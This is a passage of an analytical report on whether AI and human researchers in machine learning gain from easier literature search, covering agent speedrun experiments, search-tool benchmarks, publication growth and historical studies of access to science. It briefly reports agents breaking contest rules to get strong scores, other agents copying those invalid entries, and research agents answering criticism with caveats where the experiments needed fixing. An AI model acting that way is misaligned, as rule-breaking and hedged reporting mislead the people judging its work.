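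Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five procedures for organizing the agent's attempts, and repeated everything three times. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table averages the results with hints over the five procedures:

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
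| Text description | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Short paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and text | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

Pseudocode at least doubled what o3-mini, an OpenAI model, could recover. Of the hints tested, the short paper is the most similar to what a literature search would find. With that hint alone, every model recovered less than 20%, which is not clearly better than with no hint. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attempted the complicated change and wrote faulty code, whereas without a hint it often left the working program unchanged.

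The researchers also tried adding documentation. One task was the move to FlexAttention, which was so new that the models might not have known about it. When the prompt included a blog post about FlexAttention with examples, the share recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1.

Another experiment shows how much the starting code matters. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of one speed-up when it started from the previous human record. When it started from its own attempt at that previous record, it recovered only about 20%, and by the next record it recovered nothing. The hints were equally good both times, but the agent's own code was a worse starting point.

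These models date from early 2025 or before, and the finding that agents can't implement known methods is out of date. Agents in 2026 write and debug training code for days at a time. According to METR (2026), four official speedrun records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person, though METR considers the agents' contributions relatively shallow. The benchmark still shows that a paper helps only a reader who can turn it into working code. A more capable agent should get more out of the same paper, unless it already knows what the paper teaches.

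### Agents that could read the human entries

In May 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that develops models and tools for autonomous research, entered two agents in the speedrun's optimizer track. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Contestants may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Over two weeks the agents ran about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude finished with a record of 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry of 2,990.

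The agents could read the files behind past records, as well as pull requests, the proposed changes that contestants post publicly before the organizer accepts them. One could object that the agents mostly copied these open human submissions. Prime Intellect largely concedes this in its own account, which describes the agents as good at tuning and combining methods but in need of new human records to keep improving. The agents' failure when restricted to new ideas is consistent with that description.

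The last stretch shows how much the agents depended on human work. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, recalls that a day or two before publication the team noticed its agents no longer held the record and restarted them with the recent human records. Claude's best result then improved from 3,040 steps to 2,930. If the restart began from the 2,990-step entry, people accounted for about 50 of the 110 steps saved and Claude for about 60. Claude built its final recipe around methods that contestants had posted.

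The criticism is fair about the agents' originality, but it supports the value of access, because the purpose of literature review is to find other people's methods and build on them. The agents improved when they got newer work to read. However, that work was unusually useful because it was working code, sometimes only days old, that somebody had already tested on exactly the same model and data. A typical paper describes a method on a different model, and readers have to find out whether it works on theirs.

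Prime Intellect also traced when each agent first saw an idea and first tried it, and some delays were long. Claude took about 14.6 hours to read the scripts from the speedrun's other tracks. There it found NorMuon, a variant of Muon that rescales the rows of each update, and put it on a list for later. Codex tried NorMuon early but then took about 74 hours to try MuonEq, which does nearly the same thing at an earlier point in the calculation.

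Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions once its run had started. Claude found Contra-Muon, a variant that ended up in both agents' final recipes, only because Claude had stopped working and the restart made it fetch the latest submissions. So in this case slow literature review held up an agent's progress. The agent knew where to look but didn't look again, so a better search engine wouldn't have helped. Prime Intellect recommends building a periodic check into the agent's routine.

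Open access also spreads mistakes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, an account of another public contest with many AI-assisted entries, describes agents making small changes to leading submissions. This spread good ideas quickly. But some entries got unusually strong scores by going outside the contest's guidelines, and other agents copied those too and continued with the same invalid approach.

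The May runs can't show how much the human submissions helped, because both agents could see them. The team also intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress but sometimes to redirect an agent that was stuck on one method or breaking the rules.

### The same contest without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that its agents had paid too much attention to open submissions, so it cut them off from the internet for its next experiment. Its report, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), covers 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human claim was 2,600. They knew that better methods existed but had to work them out themselves.

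Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful components resembled published ones.

No model could look anything up, so search can't explain the difference between 8% and 82%. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but the better ones ran their experiments better. Weaker models would drop a whole family of methods after one disappointing run. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalization step because of bugs in its own scaling code. After the rest of the recipe had changed, Opus 5 retested a setting it had already tuned and set a new record. Fable 5 combined changes that hurt on their own but helped together, and one late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

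Fable 5 also improved with more time. After its first day it had reached 3,010 steps, closing about 41% of the gap. It doubled that share over the following week or so, with no new information except the results of its own experiments.

The agents could still draw on literature from their training data, so this is weaker support than it appears for the view that experiments matter more than reading. Prime Intellect acknowledges that the models' training data ended at different dates, which made some papers unavailable to some of them. Part of Fable 5's lead could come from having more papers, or more recent ones, in its training data, but nobody has measured how much.

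GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, but its results could be used to argue either that access to human entries helps or that it doesn't. It reached 2,950 steps in May with access and only 3,234 in August without it. But its best August run lasted 1.1 days, while the May work took two weeks and included restarts, help from people and notes passed on by Claude. In the first phase of the May experiment, before the agents exchanged notes, Codex had access to the same kind of submissions and still got only to 3,296. Prime Intellect also changed the starting recipe and the rules for accepting a record between the two experiments.

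In another test without internet access, Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench*, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made on the speedrun. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, and their results were measured against five months of human work. The 9.3% and Fable 5's 81.7% are shares of different stretches of progress, so they don't show a ninefold improvement. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models, continued the most promising one and reported the best result.

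Intology's agents spent most of their compute tuning hyperparameters. Two of the three systems, Claude Code and Karpathy's Autoresearch, often considered changes to the algorithm but tended not to implement them. Papers are unlikely to help such agents much, because the agents already have ideas that they don't test.

### Reading after the first attempts fail

In April 2026 SkyPilot, whose software runs computing jobs across cloud services, published a test in which Claude Code had to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors. The agent worked first without outside reading and then with it. The task was to make an existing model run faster rather than to train a better one.

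The agent first worked only from the program's own code. Its four attempts changed the speed by between −2.8% and +0.9%, all within the noise. It then read papers and studied competing programs. Over about three hours and more than 30 experiments, costing $29 in total, it found five changes worth keeping. SkyPilot reports that these changes made text generation 15.1% faster on an Intel processor and 5% faster on an ARM one.

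Other people's code was more useful than papers. According to SkyPilot, a modified version of llama.cpp and the version for Nvidia graphics chips directly informed two of the five changes. For example, the Nvidia version already merged two operations into one pass through memory, while the version for ordinary processors still did them separately. One paper proposed merging a much larger group of operations, but the agent tried this and failed because it would have required changing how llama.cpp loads a model's weights.

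It's unclear how much of the success came from reading. After the failed attempts, the agent concluded from its own experiments that memory speed was the limit, not calculation, and switched to reducing memory accesses. SkyPilot didn't run a second agent that continued from the same point without outside reading, and such an agent might have found some of the same changes.

The 15.1% gain is doubtful too. Before the changes, the program produced an average of 41.37 tokens a second over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.24. Afterwards the average was 47.62, so the gain is about a third of that standard deviation. SkyPilot itself advises trusting a result only if the standard deviation is below 2% of the average, and here it is above 46%.

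Four runs at 50 tokens a second and one at 7 would give almost exactly the published average and spread for the old version. If that is what happened, one stalled run on a shared machine accounts for the entire gain, and the new version is slightly slower than the old one on a normal run. SkyPilot is confident that the new version is faster because results improved on both processors, but the ARM baseline was also very noisy. In a steadier comparison that covered three of the changes, text generation improved by 0.9% and prompt processing by 2.5%.

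Even without the speed measurements, the test shows that reading changed what the agent tried, but not that the new ideas were much better.

### Open questions and the open web

The speedrun and llama.cpp both give an agent a number to improve. Much research has no such number, and choosing what to measure is part of the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model that works on tabular data.

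For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, GPU credits and full access to the web. Neither original paper was public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed problems with rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to step in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

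Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature review and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the finished papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work. The paper on personas had 16 references, compared with 52 in the original, and the paper on tables had 36, compared with 69. The number of references is a crude measure, but the author who reviewed the paper on tables also saw no original positive contribution in it and compared it unfavourably with two earlier works.

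A bigger collection of papers probably wouldn't have made either project succeed. The agents rejected their early ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

They also made poor use of information they already had. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders found later. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. An agent that doesn't fix its experiments after direct criticism of its own draft seems unlikely to do so because of a warning in someone else's paper.

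The trial runs, however, offer slight evidence that reviewing the literature in depth helps. When the model's extended reasoning was switched off, the agents only skimmed the literature, and their papers were worse. But reasoning affects everything an agent does, so the skimming may not have caused the drop in quality.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. When the project on tables was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same problems came up. All of these agents had web access, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it.

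### Taking the papers away

Few controlled tests appear to remove only paper search from a machine-learning agent. Two studies discussed earlier come close. Li and colleagues removed the selection of relevant papers, but they did so in a system that reproduces results rather than improving on them. Wang and colleagues gave a model tidy records of experiments, which are easier to use than papers.

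Prime Intellect came closer to testing this before its August runs, when it gave a few agents a tool for searching papers. It found that agents without the tool were "slightly more creative", but it published no scores for the comparison, and an agent can be more creative without making faster progress. Still, the observation fits what happened in May, when the agents spent much of their effort on other people's submissions.

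The closest to a complete comparison comes from Paper Lantern (2026), a company that sells the search tool it tested. The tool draws on over two million computer-science papers and returns advice on how to apply them. The company ran Claude Code twice on the same task, improving the training of a very small language model with about 7 million weights. Each run had 100 five-minute experiments, and only one run had the search tool.

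The agent with the tool lowered the model's loss by 4.05%, compared with 3.67% for the agent without it. The company then trained the best recipe from each run for two hours, and the recipe found with the tool finished with a loss 3.2% lower than the other. During its run, the agent with the tool directly tried ideas from 25 papers.

One of the company's examples shows how a paper could help. Both agents thought of halving the batch size. The agent with the search tool found a rule for doing this safely, which was to divide the learning rate by √2 with each halving, and followed it successfully twice in a row. A rule like this can save a lot of trial and error because the right learning rate for a smaller batch isn't obvious.

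The company's account of the agent without the tool is inconsistent, though. The company says that halving the batch size failed for that agent, but also lists the change as the agent's biggest success.

The comparison has larger problems. The agent without the tool could still search the web, so the test measures what a specialized search tool adds to ordinary search. Paper Lantern gave both agents the same number of experiments rather than the same total time, so time spent reading didn't count. Each agent was also run only once. The two recipes scored almost the same after five minutes of training but clearly differed after two hours, so the five-minute scores that guided both agents were poor predictors of longer training. A second pair of runs could easily reverse the result.

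A proper test would not be very expensive. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day. If these differences follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of a single run is about 48 steps. Suppose access to papers saves 50 steps, or about 7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. A lab would need about 15 runs with papers and 15 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that saving at the 5% significance level.

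Thirty one-day runs on eight chips each would take 5,760 chip-hours, or about $14,400 at the $2.50 an hour used earlier, plus the cost of the model. With only three runs in each group, the lab would fail to detect the same benefit about three times out of four.

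## Has the literature grown too large to search and trust?

Paper Lantern's search tool draws on more than two million computer-science papers. A literature that large slows research only if useful findings get lost in it or researchers can't tell which findings to believe. Its size alone doesn't prove that machine learning needs better search, though people often treat it as proof.

### How fast the field publishes

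Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the best-known general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. ICML received 1,037 submissions in 2015 and 12,107 in 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. The number doubled the next year to 24,661 (ICML's latest fact sheet, 2026).

| Conference | Submissions, earlier year | Submissions, latest year | Growth | Accepted, latest year |
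|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 1,037 (2015) | 24,661 (2026) | 24 times | 6,552 |
| ICLR | 490 (2017) | 19,525 (2026) | 40 times | 5,355 |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times | 5,290 |

The recent ICLR figures come from ICLR's retrospective on its review process (2026), and the 2017 figure comes from Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*. The NeurIPS row comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR received 11,603 submissions in 2025, according to its fact sheet, so submissions grew by 68% from 2025 to 2026. Submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, grew more slowly, by 24% to 16,092 in 2026, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

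There are fewer distinct papers than submissions, because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers in 2026, and researchers withdrew another 5,042. Many of these probably went to ICML a few weeks later.

Accepted papers are a safer count. The latest editions of the three conferences accepted a total of 17,197 papers. At one minute per abstract, reading all the abstracts would take about 36 eight-hour days. At the same pace, the abstracts of the 270 papers ICML accepted in 2015 would have taken four and a half hours.

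Much of the literature never goes through a conference. Researchers post most of their papers on arXiv, a public website, before anyone has reviewed them. Li and Zhao (2026) indexed a copy of arXiv's catalogue with 3.16 million records for *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, though these records also cover physics, mathematics and other subjects.

The complaint also predates the recent surge. In *Distilling Information from a Flood*, Henderson and Brunskill (2018) reported that about 106,000 works published online in 2017 contained the term "machine learning". They thought it had become nearly impossible for one researcher to keep up with even a single popular subfield. They expected people to miss relevant papers and invent the same things twice, but didn't measure how often either happens.

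### More papers, but how many more findings?

By the conferences' own standards, the number of good papers has grown about as fast as the number submitted. ICML accepted 26% of submissions in 2015 and 27% in 2026. But reviewers probably judge a paper partly against the others they review, so a conference could keep accepting a quarter of its submissions even if the average paper got worse.

The NeurIPS chairs would dispute part of this. They say they accepted fewer papers than their venue could hold, and that scientific merit mattered far more than space. But they admit that growth makes reviewing noisier, because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers and new topics appear before many experts on them exist.

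In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe rising concern about a large volume of submissions that "do not necessarily advance the field". They single out people who submit many small variations on one theme, and they think generative AI makes the problem worse. ICLR has limited how many papers each person may submit to its 2027 conference.

AI has also made papers' references less reliable. The ICLR chairs found many submissions citing documents that don't exist or getting the details of real ones badly wrong. Software flagged the suspicious references, at least three people checked each flagged paper, and the chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. Most people in the GHOSTCITE survey follow citations from one paper to the next, and researchers who do this can waste time on bad references.

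The number of useful findings has probably grown too, since far more people now work on machine learning and some of them produce things like Muon. But nobody has a good count, so it's hard to say whether the number has doubled, grown 24-fold or something in between.

Searching can get harder even as the number of useful papers grows. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a researcher skims titles and abstracts, which catches 90% of the useful papers but also lets through 5% of the useless ones. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, 20 of them useful, the researcher is left with 67 papers to read, 18 of them useful. If the field grows to 20,000 papers a year, 40 of them useful, the same skimming leaves 1,034 papers to read, 36 of them useful. The researcher has to read about 15 times as many papers to find twice as many useful ones.

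A better filter would fix most of this. If a tool let through only 0.25% of the useless papers, the pile would shrink to 86 papers. So the growth of the literature makes a good search tool more valuable, provided the tool can separate useful papers from useless ones.

### Where attention goes in a large field

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans argue that size itself slows a field down. They suggest that readers and reviewers who face too many papers stop giving new ideas the attention needed to understand them and fall back on work that everyone already knows. New ideas also compete with each other, so few gradually build up a following.

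They tested this on about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from about 44% to a little over 20%. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

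If machine learning works like this, researchers may be overlooking good ideas in papers that almost nobody reads. But citations measure attention, which can concentrate on a few papers for good reasons. Thousands of papers cite Adam because thousands of researchers train their models with it. Chu and Evans's data also stop in 2014, before most of the growth in machine learning. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, appeared in 2017, when the field was already large, yet it replaced most earlier methods in language processing within a few years.

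Machine-learning researchers can also filter the literature without reading all of it. They hear from colleagues about methods that worked, they sometimes run new code the day it is posted, and a high score on a public benchmark can draw their attention to a method from an unknown group. *The Polar Express* went from paper to speedrun in about five months, which suggests that these filters can work quickly, at least for a method that improves something people already use.

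They probably work less well for an idea that has no code, or one from a field whose researchers have no contact with people in machine learning. Benchmarks favor the method with the largest reported gain, so they are a good filter only if the reported gains are real.

### When somebody repeats the experiment

Sharan Narang, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google checked many such gains in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Researchers had published many changes to the Transformer, each with results showing that it helped. Narang and colleagues compared dozens of these changes in one codebase on the same language tasks, including question answering, summarization and translation.

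Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes such as a different activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), changes that made the model larger or slower, and methods first developed in the same codebase. The last group suggests that a gain can depend on software details that no paper mentions, which is a particular problem for anyone hoping to learn what works by reading.

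The test may have been too harsh. Narang and colleagues mostly kept the hyperparameters fixed, so a change that needed a different learning rate would have looked worse than it was. They considered this reasonable, since a method that works only after careful tuning is less useful. The optimizer papers had the opposite bias, because they compared new methods with a poorly tuned AdamW. When Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned the optimizers fairly, they found much smaller gains, which shrank as models grew.

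These retests cover two kinds of method, and one of them is five years old, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they do show that a published gain is often a poor guide to what another team will get.

Unreliable papers make literature synthesis more valuable, because one paper proves so little. Suppose that one new method in five really works. If a method works, a team testing it reports a success 80% of the time. If it doesn't, a weak baseline or plain luck still produces a reported success 20% of the time. Then

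chance that it works after one success = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

A second, independent success raises the chance from about 50% to 80%, but a reader who finds only the inventors' paper won't know about it. The second team's result may be hard to find, since it could be one row of a table in a paper about something else.

As with reports of failure, the second result adds little evidence if both teams copied the same bad settings. Checking whether they did takes much longer than counting results.

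Henderson and Brunskill wanted machine learning to borrow two methods from medicine for reviewing its literature. In a systematic review, researchers set out in advance which studies they will include and then try to find all of them. In a meta-analysis, they combine the studies' results statistically. Machine learning suits meta-analysis in one respect, because papers keep comparing new methods against the same few baselines. A researcher could pool those baseline results to see how much a standard method's performance varies between teams.

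Pooling might have exposed the AdamW problem early. If one team's AdamW reaches a given loss in half as many steps as another's on a similar model, one team has tuned it badly, and a careful reader could notice this without training anything. But teams use different data and model sizes, so few pairs of results would be close enough to compare. Henderson and Brunskill point out that researchers have an incentive to find conditions where the baseline does poorly, so pooled results would probably understate how good the baseline is.

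In 2018, they blamed the shortage of such work partly on conferences, which might reject a meta-analysis for lack of novelty. arXiv has since restricted a related kind of paper, the review article. In computer science, it now accepts reviews only after a journal or conference has accepted them, Tay reports in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?* The site blamed an "unmanageable influx" of reviews that language models had made easy to write, many of them little more than annotated lists. The field is therefore getting more reviews, but not necessarily more careful synthesis.

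But the same unreliability limits what even a careful synthesis can do. Narang's team and Wen's team both had to train models to reach their conclusions. They could have become suspicious from reading the original papers, but they couldn't have learned which methods would survive retesting. And if gains depend on the codebase, a lab has to test a method in its own code, however many other teams have succeeded with it. A synthesis can help the lab choose which five methods out of fifty to test, but the lab usually still has to run those five tests.

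### How much do search tools find?

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, has tested whether Undermind, an AI search tool that his library subscribes to, can find the papers included in published systematic reviews. It found roughly 30 to 80% of each review's papers in about eight minutes.

Tay considers these reviews an easy test, since they often cover narrow questions with settled vocabulary. He thinks Undermind and similar tools miss papers partly by design. Their makers want to give researchers a useful set of papers quickly, so they favour precision (the share of listed papers that are relevant) over recall (the share of relevant papers listed). Elicit, the assistant that started this dispute, has since turned to systematic reviews. Tay notes that it reported 85% recall in February 2026, but this is Elicit's own figure.

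The results are much lower for surveys of language-model research. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) took 72 highly cited surveys and the 3,815 papers their writers had sorted into categories, about 53 per survey. They gave seven commercial research agents only the topic of each survey and asked them to find and organize the papers.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
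| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found about 11 of the 53 papers on average. That model is now old, but a repeat with three current agents reached a recall of only 25.1%. The newer agents gained recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

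Part of the gap between Tay's results and these probably comes from the difference in targets. A systematic review has written rules for what to include, so two people following them should end up with similar lists. The writer of a survey has much more freedom, and a second expert on the same topic would surely choose a somewhat different set of 53 papers.

The scoring also doesn't count finding the original survey, which the agent did in 119 of the 504 runs. A researcher who found the survey would have the expert's whole list, but finding it didn't raise the agent's recall, because a survey doesn't cite itself.

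TaxoBench also tests literature synthesis separately, by giving language models the right papers to sort into a hierarchy of categories. The experts' hierarchies averaged 4.86 levels, and every model's were shallower on average. When models did match the experts' depth, they did so by splitting the set of papers into fragments.

This may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems. A standard measure of how similar two groupings are gives about 0% for random grouping and 100% for identical grouping. On this measure, the models' groupings scored 35.8% against the experts', while two people who sorted the same papers independently scored only 22.9% against each other. On a measure that accounts for the whole hierarchy, the two people agreed much better with each other and with the expert than the models did. Still, there is clearly no single correct way to organize a literature.

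### Searching from an unsolved problem

Surveys start from a topic that already has a name, but a researcher with a new problem may not know what the useful papers are about or what words they contain. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this situation.

Researchers rewrote each of 476 influential computer-science papers as an unsolved problem, leaving out the solution. An agent reads the problem, searches papers published at least three months before the original, and submits a ranked list of up to ten. It scores points for finding the original paper's references, which language models had already graded by how much each contributed to the paper.

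The measure is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Every relevant paper has a gain, which is higher for more important papers. The gain counts for less the further down the list the paper appears:

DCG = sum over places 1 to 10 of gain / log₂(place + 1)

nDCG@10 = the list's DCG / the DCG of the best possible list

A perfect list scores 1, and a list with nothing relevant scores 0. Suppose there are three relevant papers, with gains of 3, 2 and 1. The best possible list has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or about 4.76. An agent that finds all three but ranks them in reverse order scores 0.79. An agent that finds only the most important paper scores 0.63 if it ranks that paper first and 0.27 if it ranks it fourth.

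Claude Opus 5 did best of the models tested, averaging 0.284. Claude Sonnet 5 came second with 0.189, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.164. Opus 5 found at least one relevant paper for 72.3% of the problems. Among problems with enough relevant papers for the comparison, it found three or more for 32.1% and five or more for 6.7%.

Ding and colleagues also worked out where Opus 5 lost points. The best possible list from the papers its searches found would have scored 0.480, so more than half of the possible score was lost because the searches missed relevant papers. Leaving out relevant papers it had found lowered the score to 0.386, and poor ranking lowered it further to 0.284.

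Searching more wasn't enough to fix this. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 searches and other tool calls per problem and scored 0.151, while Opus 5 made 21. But training a small model on successful searches for earlier papers doubled its score from 0.082 to 0.166. Current scores may therefore be a poor guide to what agents will manage in a year.

Tay sees something similar in his collection of searches that disappointed users of his library's tool. Most are broad questions that cross disciplines or connect areas with no shared vocabulary. Neal Haddaway, a specialist in evidence synthesis whom Tay quotes, finds that AI tends to miss small subfields when asked only what research exists. A tool that misses them could reinforce the concentration that Chu and Evans describe by sending everyone to the same well-known papers. It could also miss useful ideas from distant fields, such as the 1933 iteration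 used in Muon.

### Finding a paper and not opening it

When an agent knows more exactly what it is looking for, getting the right paper into the search results may be easier than identifying it. Li and Zhao gave a language-model agent 540 questions that each describe one paper. With short keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions, or 88%. The agent named the right paper for only 133, or 24.6%.

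In 277 cases the paper was in the agent's results, but the agent never opened it and gave a wrong answer. Low ranking doesn't fully explain this, because even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent failed to open it 47% of the time.

Li and Zhao then made the agent look inside a paper after each search before it could continue. The agent made 27% more searches within papers, though often in the wrong ones, and it opened the right paper for 199 questions instead of 191. Accuracy stayed at 24.6% because the agent correctly answered 60 questions it had previously missed and missed 60 it had previously answered correctly.

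The test made searching unusually easy because the researchers had loaded the full text of the target papers into the index, and it used only one model. Still, it suggests that a larger index or a faster search engine won't necessarily solve the problem, since the agent already had most of the papers and chose badly among them.

### What a low score means for a researcher

A researcher who wants to speed up attention may need only one of the 53 papers in a survey, either one with a method that works or a convincing report that the idea has failed. So a recall of 21% doesn't mean that an agent does a fifth of the job.

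Whether a tool with low recall is good enough depends on how many papers contain the thing the researcher needs. Suppose the tool has a 21% chance of finding any given relevant paper, independently of the others. If ten papers describe the technique, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.79¹⁰ = 91%

If only one paper describes it, the chance is still 21%. The real chances will differ, because a tool that misses one paper from an unfamiliar field will probably miss related papers too. But the pattern matches INSPIRE, where the best agent usually found one relevant paper but seldom several.

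Citation lists are also an imperfect standard. People cite papers out of courtesy or to satisfy a reviewer, and they leave out work that influenced them. They may never have seen the most useful paper. INSPIRE's graders tried to keep only references that had contributed to the solution, but most problems have more than one solution. An agent that found excellent papers for a different approach would score nothing for them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only whether an agent recovers the sources of the published solution.

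The scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen the original paper in training and remember what it cited. Ding and colleagues couldn't rule this out. Neither recall nor nDCG@10 measures whether the papers would have sped up anyone's research.

A search tool's low score matters most when the paper it misses is the only one of its kind. Common techniques appear in many papers and in code that researchers already use, so a tool that misses most of those papers will still find the technique. A careful retest that found no gain, or an odd method from another field, may appear in only one paper with few citations. If a lab's search misses that paper, the lab will probably run the experiment anyway.

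## What happened in other fields when prior work became easier or harder to reach?

Economists have measured what happened when scientists in other fields lost access to prior work in wartime, or gained it when books became cheaper or a library opened nearby. In mathematics, AI tools have recently found papers that experts had missed, which is closer than these changes in access to what a search tool would do for machine learning. Nobody has tested how much slower machine-learning researchers work when they are cut off from the literature.

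The economists mostly studied people who couldn't get hold of a journal, book or patent. A machine-learning researcher can usually open any paper for free but may not know which one to open. Large effects of access therefore don't prove that faster search would have large effects.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Before 1914, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, calculated these delays from the stamps librarians put on each issue. Scientists also held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies until 1926.

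Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy side in World War I with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. About 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited before the war came from the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists.

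Normal access had therefore made the biochemists about 1.5 times as productive (1 / 0.67). That is more than most of the speed-ups calculated earlier for faster reading.

The war disrupted research in many other ways, which Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out as explanations. The result held when they compared scientists in the same broad field on the same side of the war, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. Scientists who relied on foreign research were no more likely to die than others. Citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to research from home, but citations to enemy research from before the war didn't fall in the same way. This suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new work, not that they refused to cite it.

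But they lost visits, conferences and private letters as well as journals, and Collins's laser builders showed how much can depend on that kind of contact. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but the output of the affected scientists still hadn't caught up by 1930, which late journals alone can't easily explain.

Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries suffered a drop about half as large. This fits the shorter delays for French and British journals, but the difference between the two drops could also be due to chance (p = 0.14).

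The drop was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, more productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as less productive ones.

Iaria and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in accessing frontier research today is identifying it among the millions of papers published each year. That would be a strong argument for better search, but they didn't measure this difficulty. They also identified the top 1% of papers by counting citations up to the present, so they knew which papers had turned out to matter, whereas a search tool has to predict this when a paper is new.

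### Cheaper books

In 1942 the US government began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) studied 334 of these reprints, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. Prices fell by 25% on average. A standard handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400, and its American publisher sold more than 600 sets.

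American science grew quickly after the war, so American citations to these books would probably have risen anyway. To account for this, Biasi and Moser compared how often English-language work cited the books with how often work in other languages did, since the programme mainly helped Americans. They also compared the reprinted books with Swiss books, which American publishers couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral.

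Combining the two comparisons, they found that the programme raised English-language citations by 67%. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021), a summary of the published study, gives this as 0.202 extra citations per book per year. The percentage is large, but it amounts to about one extra citation per book every five years.

Citations can rise without new discoveries if researchers switch to the cheaper of two similar books. Biasi and Moser looked for other signs of progress and found that patents using the reprinted books rose by 15%. Universities near a library with reprints also produced more new PhDs in mathematics. But publishers chose which books to reprint and presumably preferred those they expected to sell, so a cheaper edition of a random book would probably have had a smaller effect.

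The gains went largely to people who had lacked the books. By 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. In the published version, Biasi and Moser (2021) attribute the gains to scientists at less affluent institutions.

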